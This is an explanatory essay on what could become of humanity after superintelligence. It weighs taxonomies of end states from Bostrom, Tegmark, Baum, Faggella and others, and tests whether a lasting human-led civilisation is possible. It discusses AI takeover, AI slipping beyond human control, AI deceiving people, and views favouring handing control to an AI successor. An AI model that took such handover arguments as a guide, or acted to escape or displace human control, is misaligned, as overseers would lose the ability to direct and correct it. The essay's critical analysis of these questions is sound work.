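# End states for humanity after superintelligence, and whether a lasting human-centred civilisation is possible

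## What is the claim, and what counts as a human-centred future?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, and institutions such as companies and governments, at nearly every cognitive task. Philosophers, AI researchers and company executives argue over what would happen to humanity in the centuries or longer after it was built, and some conclude that there are few possibilities. Humans might die out, live under the care of AI systems, merge with machines or give way to a successor. The strongest version of this view is that humans could not keep directing civilisation.

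People who work on AI have begun to say that humans will not stay in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, benevolent if all went well, to rule humans permanently. He would have preferred something else, but he told her that nobody could stop superintelligence at this point, and that once it arrived, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He thought this was at least better than everyone dying. His argument runs together a forecast, a claim about what is possible and a preference.

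### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in a way that affects the argument. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* repeats Mark Zuckerberg's definition, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds from AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. An AI could outdo every individual lawyer and still be less capable than a ministry, a court system and a press working together. An argument about who would end up in charge therefore needs to compare AI with institutions as well as individuals.

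A trajectory is the path a civilisation takes over centuries or longer, whether or not it ever settles. An end state is a condition that a civilisation is very unlikely to leave once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest example. Some trajectories have no end state. In recurrent collapse, for example, civilisation keeps falling back before it can pass a certain level. This is one of four long-run futures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished, according to EA Forum's *Long-term future*.

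### The argument in four steps

1. Superintelligence comes to exist.
2. The long-run future then falls into one of a few classes.
3. A lasting human-led civilisation, meaning one in which humans keep the final say over its direction, AI systems included, is not among those classes.
4. People should therefore choose among the classes that remain.

The first step is an empirical forecast, and informed people dispute it. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sorts current opinion into two schools. One expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything people do, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The other thinks a superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his own views on where this is going, and thinks anyone with more is deluded. Amadori and colleagues describe a camp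 much like the first school, whose members expect AI to take over many human tasks while states, markets and human consumers carry on.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept of superintelligence itself. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Pinker as arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines. Pinker says that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will at some point pass the human level. This fairly answers the complaint that such comparisons make no sense, but it leaves open how far past humans the models will go and in how many fields. Superintelligence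 requires them to go far past humans in nearly all fields.

A list of possible long-run futures can always be made complete if its classes are broad enough. "Some humans exist" and "no humans exist" cover every case but tell a reader little. Narrower classes are more informative, but they make it easier to overlook a case. Sorting futures this way also requires the factual assumption that civilisation will settle into some lasting state.

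The availability premise is the claim that a lasting human-led civilisation is impossible once superintelligence exists. It is a factual claim about what could happen, and it is far more ambitious than a forecast. A forecaster identifies what will probably happen, whereas someone who holds the premise has to rule out every route to such a civilisation, in a world nobody has yet observed, by relying on theory and analogy.

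Dean W. Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks that much of his industry accepts something close to this premise. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, he describes an expectation, rarely voiced and then only quietly, that human primacy will end. Ball rejects it. It is hard to establish how many people hold this belief, since Ball says it mostly goes unspoken and Teslo is describing conversations. Some researchers dissent publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, records that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both want humans to keep control. ("Handoverism" means planning to let AI systems take charge, or being resigned to it.) Amadori and colleagues also identify a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first builders of superintelligence to keep it under their control and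 perhaps use it to maintain a world order that no one could challenge. If these adherents are right, the availability premise is false, although the humans in charge might be very few.

The conclusion, that people should choose among the remaining classes, is a value judgement, and facts about which futures are open cannot settle which of them anyone ought to want. The conclusion also assumes that superintelligence is coming whatever people decide. Teslo's acquaintance made that assumption explicit when he said that nobody could stop it. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept the availability premise and still decline to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regards not building it as the only plan he knows of that is neither a handover nor at least as bad. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI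 has committed itself in principle to the same preference, and would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), where he calls it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open problem.

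### Where AI stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, superintelligence does not exist. Outlook India notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for it, so some people may declare that it has arrived while others disagree. Current systems solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. He finds it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and still does most of his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

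A reported proof in mathematics set off much of the recent talk. On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved, with Claude's help, the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Press accounts conflict. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported two days later that the proof was still under scrutiny. ETV Bharat treated the problem as solved, while Outlook India called it unsolved and described a smaller advance, in which Claude raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. A cautious reader would treat the claim as unresolved.

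Wang took the claim as a sign that a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back. He thinks AI still lacks know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, and these gaps are not small if Pinker is right about how knowledge grows. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two, and thinks it could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could come as early as 2027. These forecasts deserve attention because some come from people close to the work. But much of the expected speed-up depends on AI systems that develop their own successors, and Outlook India points out that no system has yet done so without human help.

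### Five grades of human-centred future

People who disagree about whether a human-centred future is possible often have different futures in mind. The term covers at least five conditions, which run roughly from least to most demanding.

1. Survival: some humans are alive.
2. Welfare: those humans live well, with health, security and lives that they themselves find worth living.
3. Self-government: humans run their own affairs, such as their laws, their communities and the upbringing of their children.
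4. Final say: humans decide the direction of civilisation as a whole and can overrule AI systems. This is human-led civilisation.
5. Permanence: humans keep that final say indefinitely.

Suppose that AI systems control the rest of the solar system and keep Earth as a protected home for humans, deflecting asteroids and stopping pandemics. People on Earth are healthy and rich, elect their own parliaments, and still argue about schools and taxes. But they are not allowed to build a rival superintelligence, and they have no vote on what happens to the other planets, which new kinds of mind are created, or whether the protection continues. This future has survival, welfare and self-government, but humans lack the final say, so it also lacks permanence.

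Whether such a future counts as a success depends on which grade a person has in mind, and public statements are often vague about that. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, quotes the research organisation RAND as aiming at "humanity's survival with agency". Protected Earth might well qualify, because agency can mean self-government without the final say. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ask for "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". The people of protected Earth would have the agency and most of the freedom, but not the control. In an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", which suggests survival, perhaps welfare, and little else.

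Some classifications put outcomes from different grades under one heading. Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" for the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then either die out or be permanently disempowered, losing any effective influence over its own future. They acknowledge that humans survive in some of these scenarios, but defend the label by arguing that extinction is the most common prediction and that the other outcomes are of similar magnitude and just as irrevocable. Irrevocability is a reason to call both outcomes end states, but the claim that they are of similar magnitude is a value judgement that someone who cares a good deal about welfare could reject.

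The grades also don't specify which humans are meant. Ball raises the possibility that a few people hold extraordinary power while everyone else loses theirs. Humans would then literally have the final say, but most would not even have self-government. Anyone who claims that "humanity" stays in control therefore has to say how many people share that control.

Permanence is by far the most fragile of the five, because even a small yearly chance of losing control becomes a near certainty over a long enough span. But proving that humans cannot keep the final say forever would refute only permanence, not survival, welfare, self-government or the final say itself. If humans directed civilisation for ten thousand years after superintelligence and then lost control, they would still have directed it for about twice as long as writing has existed. The availability premise therefore depends on what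 "lasting" means. If it means "forever", the premise is easier to defend, but people could still choose a very long period of human leadership. If it means "for many centuries", the premise rules out far more and needs much better support.

### Impossible, unlikely, unstable, undesirable

Critics of a human-led future make four different complaints about it, often in the same breath.

A lasting human-centred civilisation is impossible only if no sequence of choices, however wise or lucky, leads to it, so one workable route would refute the claim. The size of the gap between humans and AI matters because "far exceeds" sets a minimum but no maximum. Wang thinks an AI a thousand times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible to control. According to NDTV Profit, Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system, one that faithfully pursues the goals its makers intended, could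 slip beyond human control. They propose limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and relaxing the limit as safety measures and human abilities improve. In effect, they accept that control may fail if the gap is wide enough, but deny that such a gap is inevitable. The availability premise could therefore be true of some superintelligences and false of others.

Calling a lasting human-centred future unlikely is a weaker claim than calling it impossible, and whether it is true depends on what people do. Christiano, who is among the more worried forecasters, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI in whatever way is fastest and easiest. He hopes precautions would improve those odds, though he still thinks the risk would be exceptionally high. An even chance of takeover is a terrible risk, but it falls far short of showing that humans cannot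 stay in charge. Avoiding a takeover, however, would not by itself guarantee that humans keep the final say for long.

An arrangement is unstable if it tends to collapse unless somebody maintains it. As far as Mowshowitz can tell, each proposed alternative to a handover either involves something worse or is "severely unstable" and would collapse. Ball's picture of how humans lose their primacy also involves instability. He imagines companies that run better without human managers, which gives their owners a strong incentive to give up control. Such incentives are a reason to expect drift, but they do not show that no law or institution could prevent it. The useful questions about an unstable arrangement are what would maintain it, who would pay for that, and how long they could keep it going.

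Calling a human-centred future "undesirable" is a different sort of complaint, because it doesn't depend on whether that future is possible. Daniel Faggella, whose hope for a "worthy successor" to humans is the subject of TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, could accept that human leadership is possible and still want something else. Alexander's view is close to this but gentler. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he writes in a passage that Teslo quotes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". That preference makes sense only if humans still have some control to give away.

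Ball made the same distinction in the lecture on which his essay is based. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that the view is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. If he is right about his colleagues, a credible way for humans to stay in charge would change many of their minds, but it would not persuade someone who wants humanity to have a successor.

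## Which end states have been proposed?

The claim that humanity's long-run future narrows to a few outcomes requires a list of those outcomes, and several writers have made one. The older lists come from philosophers and scientists who wanted to organise a subject that had mostly belonged to theology and science fiction. The newer lists tend to be shorter, and their writers are more often arguing for a position. The place of human rule in each list depends on how its writer sorted the futures, and a writer who sorts them by level of technology may never mention who is in charge.

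### Levels and paths of development

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, distinguished four families of scenario:

- Extinction: the human species ends, either because everyone dies or because people change so much that their descendants belong to a different species.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation keeps falling back and recovering, as described earlier.
- Plateau: civilisation levels off, at or somewhat above its present state, and stays there.
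- Posthumanity: technology changes the basic conditions of life far beyond anything in history.

Humanity's possible futures can be drawn as lines on a graph of level of development over time. A line can drop to zero, go up and down, flatten out or rise beyond the top of the graph. The graph does not show who governs.

The posthuman family is much broader than its name suggests. Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of several features, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and widespread mental abilities well beyond the current human maximum. More than a trillion people with ordinary lifespans and elected governments would therefore count, as would a society of machines in which humans had no influence. Since this family can include civilisations that humans lead and ones they don't, the four families cannot show that human rule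 is impossible. Extinction is almost as broad, because it covers both a war that kills everyone and a slow change that each generation of parents welcomes.

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture gives one reason to expect the line to climb. He suggests that if people never effectively stop doing research and development, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which corners fill first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills up. On this view, funding decisions and national rivalries mostly affect when a capability arrives, not whether it does.

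Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even as they carry on with other research. The second exception matters a great deal for superintelligence, because it includes the case where people permanently refuse to build it but go on curing diseases and improving power stations. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable is therefore relying on something like the conjecture, and has to explain why this exception won't apply.

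Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't settle whether humans will stay in charge. Bostrom points out that people who gain a capability can choose how to use it, or not use it at all. The outcome may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and cultures, individual choices and chance. A civilisation could be able to hand its government over to machines and decide not to, just as several countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to.

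Bostrom thinks it is sensible to make lists like this, although people forecast even the next decade badly, because predictions don't always get harder with distance. A traveller's position one hour into her journey may be very uncertain, while her arrival after five hours is close to certain. He also counts ruling out even one scenario as a kind of foresight. The availability premise is an attempt to rule out a scenario, which is reasonable, but it needs its own justification.

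Bostrom mentions that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one state for good or return to states it has already been in. This does not prove that history must end in a fixed condition or a cycle, because a civilisation that lives off sunlight and can spread into space is not a closed system in any useful sense. It also has so many possible states that it could go on for billions of years without repeating one. Even if a system did settle, the result does not identify the final state, which could be human-led.

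*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), by the catastrophic risk researcher Seth Baum and his co-authors, sorts possible futures into four types of trajectory. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, a radical breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the cosmos. Baum and his co-authors think a status quo trajectory is unlikely, and regard versions of the other three as possible.

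A civilisation could follow several of these four trajectories in turn. It might suffer a catastrophe, recover, invent superintelligence and then settle other star systems. Superintelligence fits most naturally under technological transformation, but that category doesn't specify who would make decisions afterwards. Humans could direct civilisation on any of the four trajectories, including catastrophe if enough of them survived. Baum and his co-authors did not set out to show that human rule would end, and they offer no support for that idea.

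### Who is in control

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve scenarios for the millennia after humanity builds superintelligence or fails to. He compared them on whether humans exist, whether they are in control, and whether they are safe and happy. "Uploads" in the table are human minds that run on computers.

| Scenario | What happens | Is there superintelligence? | Are humans in control? |
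|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live side by side under property rights | Yes | No |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules that most people welcome | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live peacefully without private property | No | Tentatively yes |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as far as it must to prevent another superintelligence | Yes | Partly |
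| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people but leaves them a feeling of control | Yes | Partly |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use the technology it produces | Yes | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans | Yes | No humans left |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | Yes | No humans left |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Yes | No |
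| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | No | Yes |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological way of life | No | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means first | No | No humans left |

Humans are in control in four of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but only one of those four, the enslaved god, includes a superintelligence. Eight of the twelve scenarios include a superintelligence. Humans have full control in one of these eight, partial control in two and none in five. These counts are not probabilities, since Tegmark could have split any scenario into three or merged it with its neighbour. But they do show that he found it much easier to imagine human control without superintelligence than with it.

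Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, in which humans confine and control a superintelligence, is a counterexample to the availability premise if it is possible and could last. Tegmark doesn't show that it would be stable. Confining the superintelligence may also be wrong if it has experiences, as the scenario's name suggests. The scenario also leaves open which humans would be in control. His "1984" scenario raises the same issue, because humans are in control there only in the sense that some officials are.

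People do not have the final say in either of his two cases of partial control. Under a gatekeeper, they can run their own affairs but cannot decide to build a second superintelligence or remove the first, which is very close to the protected Earth described earlier. Under a protector god, they have only the feeling of control, which is less than self-government. On a strict reading of human-led civilisation, neither case qualifies, and the enslaved god is the only future with superintelligence that does.

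Tegmark presents his twelve scenarios as starting points for a conversation about what people want. He doesn't claim that they cover every possibility or argue that one of them must come about.

### Faggella's forecast that humanity will fade out

Daniel Faggella argues for a narrower claim than any of these writers make. He runs Emerj, an AI research and publishing company, and has spent years interviewing researchers about what should come after humans. His prediction concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, and which many people expect to lead quickly to superintelligence. "It is most likely, in my opinion," he told TechTarget, that soon after AGI arrives humanity "would be attenuated", meaning that it would fade out. He thinks the bigger question is how it fades. He doubts that people will have much control over that either,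 but thinks they might at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

The word "attenuated" in Faggella's forecast is vague. It could mean that humans die, stop having children, turn into something else or stop mattering. In all of these cases they lose the final say, so the forecast is incompatible with a lasting human-led civilisation. But the word leaves open whether any humans survive, how well they live, and whether they still run their own towns.

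Faggella told Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that the futures people hope for fall into three groups. People in the preservation camp want nobody to build anything that goes beyond humanity, whether strong AI or brain implants. Those in the progression camp would accept enhanced brains and strong AI, but mostly as tools for human exploration and learning, with human identity and values kept at the core. The ascension camp hopes that intelligence will develop as far beyond humans as humans have developed beyond amino acids. Faggella also divides each camp by how people want to reach their preferred future, which gives a grid of nine positions. The three routes are tight national and international control, collaboration through treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, and open development without regulation.

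Faggella puts himself in the ascension camp and favours the collaborative route, but he thinks it may make sense to stay with progression for a while, because the first strong AI anyone builds won't automatically be a worthy successor. He places the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio under progression and collaboration, and considers him open to some gradual ascension later. He places another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, near the line between preservation and progression, under strict control, because Yampolskiy believes that AI must remain "a tool at most" if humanity is to avoid destruction.

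Faggella offers the grid as a guide for conversation about what people want and why, rather than as a list of possible futures. Two of his three destinations keep humans at the centre, so he regards a human-centred future as a coherent goal. But he doubts that it can last, for two main reasons.

The first argument comes from the history of life. "If we must attenuate, and I suspect we must", he tells Koetsier, adding that he suspects everything before us has done so as well. Taken literally, that is wrong, because fish still fill the oceans and single-celled organisms still outnumber everything else. But fish have no say in what humans do with the planet, so the comparison supports the claim that humans will lose the final say much better than the claim that they will disappear. It is also weak on the point that matters most here, because no earlier species designed its successor, knew that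 it was coming, or had any chance to decide against it.

His other reason concerns usefulness. People don't let goldfinches or woodlice set policy on criminal law or sewers, he says, because it would be very hard to run a society that way. He expects humans to be in a similar position beside planet-sized computers a billion times faster and more creative than they are, and he can't see what his own intelligence would add. This is a serious worry, but having nothing useful to contribute to a decision is different from having no authority over it. Humans build AI and start out with authority over it, whereas goldfinches played no part in making humans and never had authority over them. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether humans could keep their authority.

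Many people who share these worries hope that humans could keep up by merging with machines. Faggella finds this vision lovely but mostly doesn't believe it. He expects that direct links between brains and computers may play some part on the way to AGI, and he would be happy to have his own data fed into it. Once AGI exists, though, he sees few ways for a human mind to remain relevant, and he suspects that people believe otherwise because they need a reason to get up in the morning. He therefore treats merger as a temporary stage at most.

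The most he hopes for is a kind of charity. Individual human minds might be uploaded into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and live through a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of ordinary time. By the grades set out earlier, such a future has abundant welfare and survival of a sort, but no self-government and no final say. It isn't an end state for the people in it, since it would last only until the great intelligence found a more productive use for the hardware.

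Koetsier, who hosts a technology podcast, sorted the possibilities he had heard into four groups: humans become part of a larger machine mind, live on its charity, enter a simulated heaven, or hand over to machines and disappear quietly. Faggella's sugar cube fits two of these groups, so they are better read as a summary of the conversation than as a classification. None of the groups includes human rule. Koetsier would prefer a future outside all four, in which he travels and explores, perhaps with a few enhancements, and keeps his individuality.

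Faggella's interviews with nearly a thousand people who lead AI work don't show that informed opinion supports his forecast. He acknowledges that most were about how banks and drug companies use AI. He finds that most of his business contacts, including people with doctorates who know the technology well, expect to take their families to the same lake house in twenty years. Faggella thinks they are avoiding a painful thought.

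Faggella's one good example of this is Bengio, who told him some eight or nine years before the interview that the risks of AI were not worth considering even on a scale of a hundred years. Bengio later said it had taken him so long to change his mind because he worked so close to the systems that he mainly saw how stupid they were, and because he resisted the idea that his life's work might help to end humanity. The story shows that experts can ignore a danger, but an explanation of why people reject a forecast is not evidence that the forecast is true. Bengio himself moved from ignoring the danger to wanting precautions, and Faggella still places him among those who hope to keep a human core.

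In both interviews Faggella speaks of what is likely and what he suspects, so his claim is a forecast, and a weaker one than the availability premise. He is less careful in the description of his podcast, *The Trajectory*, where he states that AGI and the merger of humans with machines "are going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity", and asks only how to make that go well. A listener who started with the podcast could easily mistake the forecast for an established fact.

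Faggella's guests don't agree on what comes next. In August 2026 he spoke to David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who had recently left the British government's research agency ARIA. They discussed two descriptions of humanity's future role, "steward of the flame" and "ward of the cosmos", and Davidad refused to accept either as the one role for everybody. Two weeks later Connor Glass, whose company builds implants that connect to the nervous system, argued that the cyborg is humanity's next stage, and insisted that he was still on "team human". He evidently has more faith in merging with machines than Faggella does. In the title of his interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Faggella describes the successor as "a wiser, AI-powered civilization", which need not mean that anyone has replaced humans. Faggella also doesn't treat succession as a single outcome. In *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026),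 a podcast published by the author Robert Wright, he and Wright discuss several varieties of it, some of them to be avoided.

The plainest disagreement came at an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised on the worthy successor. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told the room: "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us." Carson was presenting the progression column of Faggella's own grid as a real possibility. His remark is not proof, and neither are Faggella's goldfinches, but it shows that someone can hear the case for succession in a room full of its supporters and still think there is another option.

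### Two futures, or seven kinds of doom

An even shorter list, from a 2026 debate among animal advocates about how to plan for AI, includes only two plausible futures. In the first, AI progress slows down, either because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop until they can make AI safe. In the second, superintelligence makes the future radically strange, with digital minds, self-replicating space probes and structures that capture most of a star's energy.

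1. AGI is general. It would replace human judgement in campaigning, policy and strategy, as well as speeding up work in laboratories.
2. Huge numbers of AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people could do 500 years' worth of research in about five.
3. Another five centuries of science would probably deliver machines that are possible in principle but far out of reach today.
4. A world with such machines would not keep today's laws, lobbies and industries. So it makes no sense to plan for a future in which AI has transformed technology but factory farms carry on as before.

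Pinker's point about experiments counts against the second step. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the cells to grow. Better simulations and more laboratories would shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much. The fourth step is a quick inference from new machines to new institutions. The English Parliament and common law survived the industrial revolution, changed but recognisable. A supporter of the two-futures view would answer that steam engines didn't replace the judgement of members of Parliament, and that AGI would. That reply is fair, and it makes the whole argument depend on the first step.

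The two futures also overlap. If AI progress stopped at the level of a human in the top one per cent of ability, the case would belong to the first future because progress had slowed. Yet the same argument predicts that nearly everybody would lose their job and that political life as we know it would probably end, which are among the effects of the second future.

Human rule is possible in more of these futures than one might expect. In the strange future, AI systems might hold control outright, or people might keep control and rely on AI to do most of the work. Both outcomes are consistent with the argument, although it includes a recommendation that people prepare for having no control at all. In the slow future, humans stay in charge because nothing has displaced them. A pause that lasts only until developers know how to make AI safe postpones the choice, so it is not an end state. If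 the developers succeed, it leads to the strange future.

The opposite approach is to take one dark-sounding outcome and split it up. People who work on AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe. Two people may both answer ten per cent and have quite different things in mind. One way of dividing up "doom" gives seven outcomes:

1. Redundancy in private life. Machines meet every human need better than other people do, as friends and artists as well as workers, and humans live on with a sense of their own inferiority.
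2. A missed utopia. People survive but never get the long, unhurried lives, free of ageing and death, that they had hoped for from AI.
3. Attrition. States fight with cheap autonomous weapons and run on machine labour, so they have little reason to care when populations shrink.
4. Violent replacement by a successor species that resembles humans in some ways and goes on to settle the universe.
5. Replacement by a "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns all available matter into something worthless because its goal happens to require it.
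6. A recipe for ruin, meaning a discovery that lets somebody destroy civilisation, such as an engineered organism against which there is no defence.
7. Prolonged torture by AI, which would be worse than extinction.

The first two are compatible with human-led civilisation. People could have the final say over obedient machines and still feel useless, or their machines might never cure ageing. "Doom" and "loss of control" are therefore different things, and someone who fears boredom may want the opposite policies from someone who fears extermination. Attrition requires only weapons and workers cheaper than people, not superintelligence, so a treaty against superintelligence would not prevent it. A recipe for ruin could strike even a world that humans were governing well.

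Everyone dies in both outcomes 4 and 5, and a p(doom) figure counts them together. People who would see some value in a civilisation of humanlike successors regard the two as very different, but someone who cares only about humans may not. This disagreement is about values, so a better list of outcomes would not resolve it. The list of seven was also never meant to cover every possible future, since it leaves out all the good ones.

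### The lists side by side

Bostrom, Tegmark, and Baum and his co-authors offer their lists mainly to organise thought, though they also argue for particular points. Faggella offers his grid for the same purpose and argues for his forecast. The two-futures view is entirely an argument, and the seven kinds of doom are presented with an argument that people should stop using one word for all of them. Only Faggella forecasts that human rule will end, and he presents this as a strong suspicion. In the table, "undated" marks views from interviews with no date.

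| List | Year | Number of classes | Sorting principle | Status of human rule | Argued for or offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2009 | 4 | Level of development over time | Left open | Offered |
| Tegmark | 2017 | 12 | Whether superintelligence exists, and who is in control | Full in 4, only 1 of them with superintelligence | Offered |
| Baum and co-authors | 2019 | 4 | Type of path | Left open | Offered |
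| Faggella's grid, in Koetsier | Undated | 3 destinations, 3 routes | What people hope for | Central in 2 of the 3 destinations | Offered |
| Faggella's forecast, in TechTarget | Undated | 1, in several forms | What is likely after AGI | Ends soon after AGI | Argued for |
| Koetsier | Undated | 4 | What becomes of individual humans | Absent | Offered |
| Two-futures view | 2026 | 2 | Whether AI progress slows down | Possible in both | Argued for |
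| Seven kinds of doom | 2025 | 7 | What people lose | Possible in some | Argued for |

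## What do the lists of end states leave out?

The second step of the argument is that, once superintelligence exists, the long-run future must fall into one of a few classes. Anyone can make such a list complete by adding "everything else", but this weakens any conclusion they draw from it. Suppose a writer lists extinction, life under AI care, merger and succession, and then rules out the first three. Succession follows only if there is no fifth possibility. If the list includes "everything else", the writer can conclude only that the future will be succession or something nobody thought of. To conclude that it will be succession, the writer needs evidence about the world showing that the extra class is empty or very improbable.

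Yes-or-no questions also produce a complete list. Three such questions are whether humans exist, whether superintelligence exists, and whether humans have the final say. They give eight combinations, but two are impossible because people who don't exist can't have the final say. The other six cover every case. In one of them, humans and superintelligence both exist and humans have the final say. The availability premise amounts to the claim that this combination will not exist in the long run, and no method of sorting can establish that.

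The number of end states on a list depends on how finely the writer divides them. If you gave every entry an equal chance, human rule would get a one in two chance on a list of "human-led" and "not human-led", but one in eight on Tegmark's list of scenarios with superintelligence. Both lists describe the same world, so the share of entries with humans in charge is not evidence about how likely human rule is.

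### A much longer list

*60+ Possible Futures*, published on the forum LessWrong, divides the possibilities much more finely than any of the lists described so far, with 73 entries in eight groups. In 22 of them nobody builds AGI, because people prevent it, die of something else first, take a different path or never work out how. The other 51 include AGI, and eight of these are in the group where humanity dies.

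Some entries describe human rule in more detail than the shorter lists do. In "Democratic AI", the AI drafts policies and predicts their effects, but carries out only those that win a majority vote. In "STEM AI", people train a superintelligence on scientific papers alone, so that it knows too little about humans to deceive them. In "Personal Assistant AI", every person has a superintelligent assistant, and the assistants keep each other in check. None comes with an argument that it would work, and STEM AI looks doubtful, since a superintelligence could probably learn a lot about people from the papers they write. But anyone who holds the availability premise has to rule out all three.

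The author calls the list a brainstorm and asks readers what is missing. A suggestion qualifies if it doesn't overlap much with an existing entry and the author thinks it has at least a 0.01% chance of happening. This threshold is low, since 73 entries at 0.01% each would have a combined probability of less than 1%. One reader suggested an AI that discovers exotic physics, leaves ordinary reality behind and ignores humanity. The author first replied that this was close enough to "Far far away AI", in which the AI leaves for another galaxy. The list now has a separate entry for it, so it grew by one without anyone learning anything new about the future.

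### Russell's three outcomes

Philosophers were making lists like these long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and enough time has passed to judge one of them. In "The Future of Mankind" (1950), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would have happened by the end of the twentieth century, unless something "quite unforeseeable" occurred:

1. Human life, and perhaps all life on Earth, would end.
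2. A catastrophe would greatly reduce the world's population, and the survivors would return to barbarism.
3. The world would unite under a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons of war.

Russell's *Der Weg zum Weltstaat*, a German version of the argument, lists the same three outcomes. He saw world government as the only alternative to the other two (The Japan Times, 2016). Because those two are catastrophes, his forecast was also a recommendation to work for world government.

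None of them happened. The century ended with about six billion people living under many governments. In *Solitary, poor, nasty, brutish and short*, Trainer (2005) counted eight countries with nuclear weapons and found that the United Nations barely had the power to collect its members' dues.

Russell expected otherwise because he thought nuclear weapons would strengthen a world government as gunpowder had strengthened kings. Medieval barons could defy a king from their castles until artillery could knock the castles down. He also thought that as long as separate states existed and fought each other, only their inefficiency could save the human race. But the comparison with gunpowder was poor. Artillery helped kings against barons, whereas a country with a few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one.

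His list left out the possibility that the world of 1950 would carry on, with rival states holding nuclear weapons but not using them on each other. It did carry on, and mutual deterrence is one likely reason. UnHerd (2021), in a short piece on the failed prediction, suggests others, including the enduring power of conservatism. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also set some limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

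Russell may still have been right that this was a very dangerous world. If it had a 2% chance each year of ending in one of his three ways, it would still have had about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. For him to be 95% sure that one of the three would happen in that time, the yearly chance would have had to be nearly 6%. He had good grounds for thinking the arrangement was unstable, but much weaker grounds for his deadline.

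His proviso doesn't excuse much of this. Even if no one in 1950 could have foreseen the Soviet Union's collapse, the rival powers had already avoided nuclear war for four decades when it came in 1991. Russell didn't need unusual foresight to include the possibility that things would carry on roughly as they were, and strategists had been writing about deterrence since the 1940s. If the proviso is broad enough to cover the continuation of the existing world, his prediction ruled nothing out.

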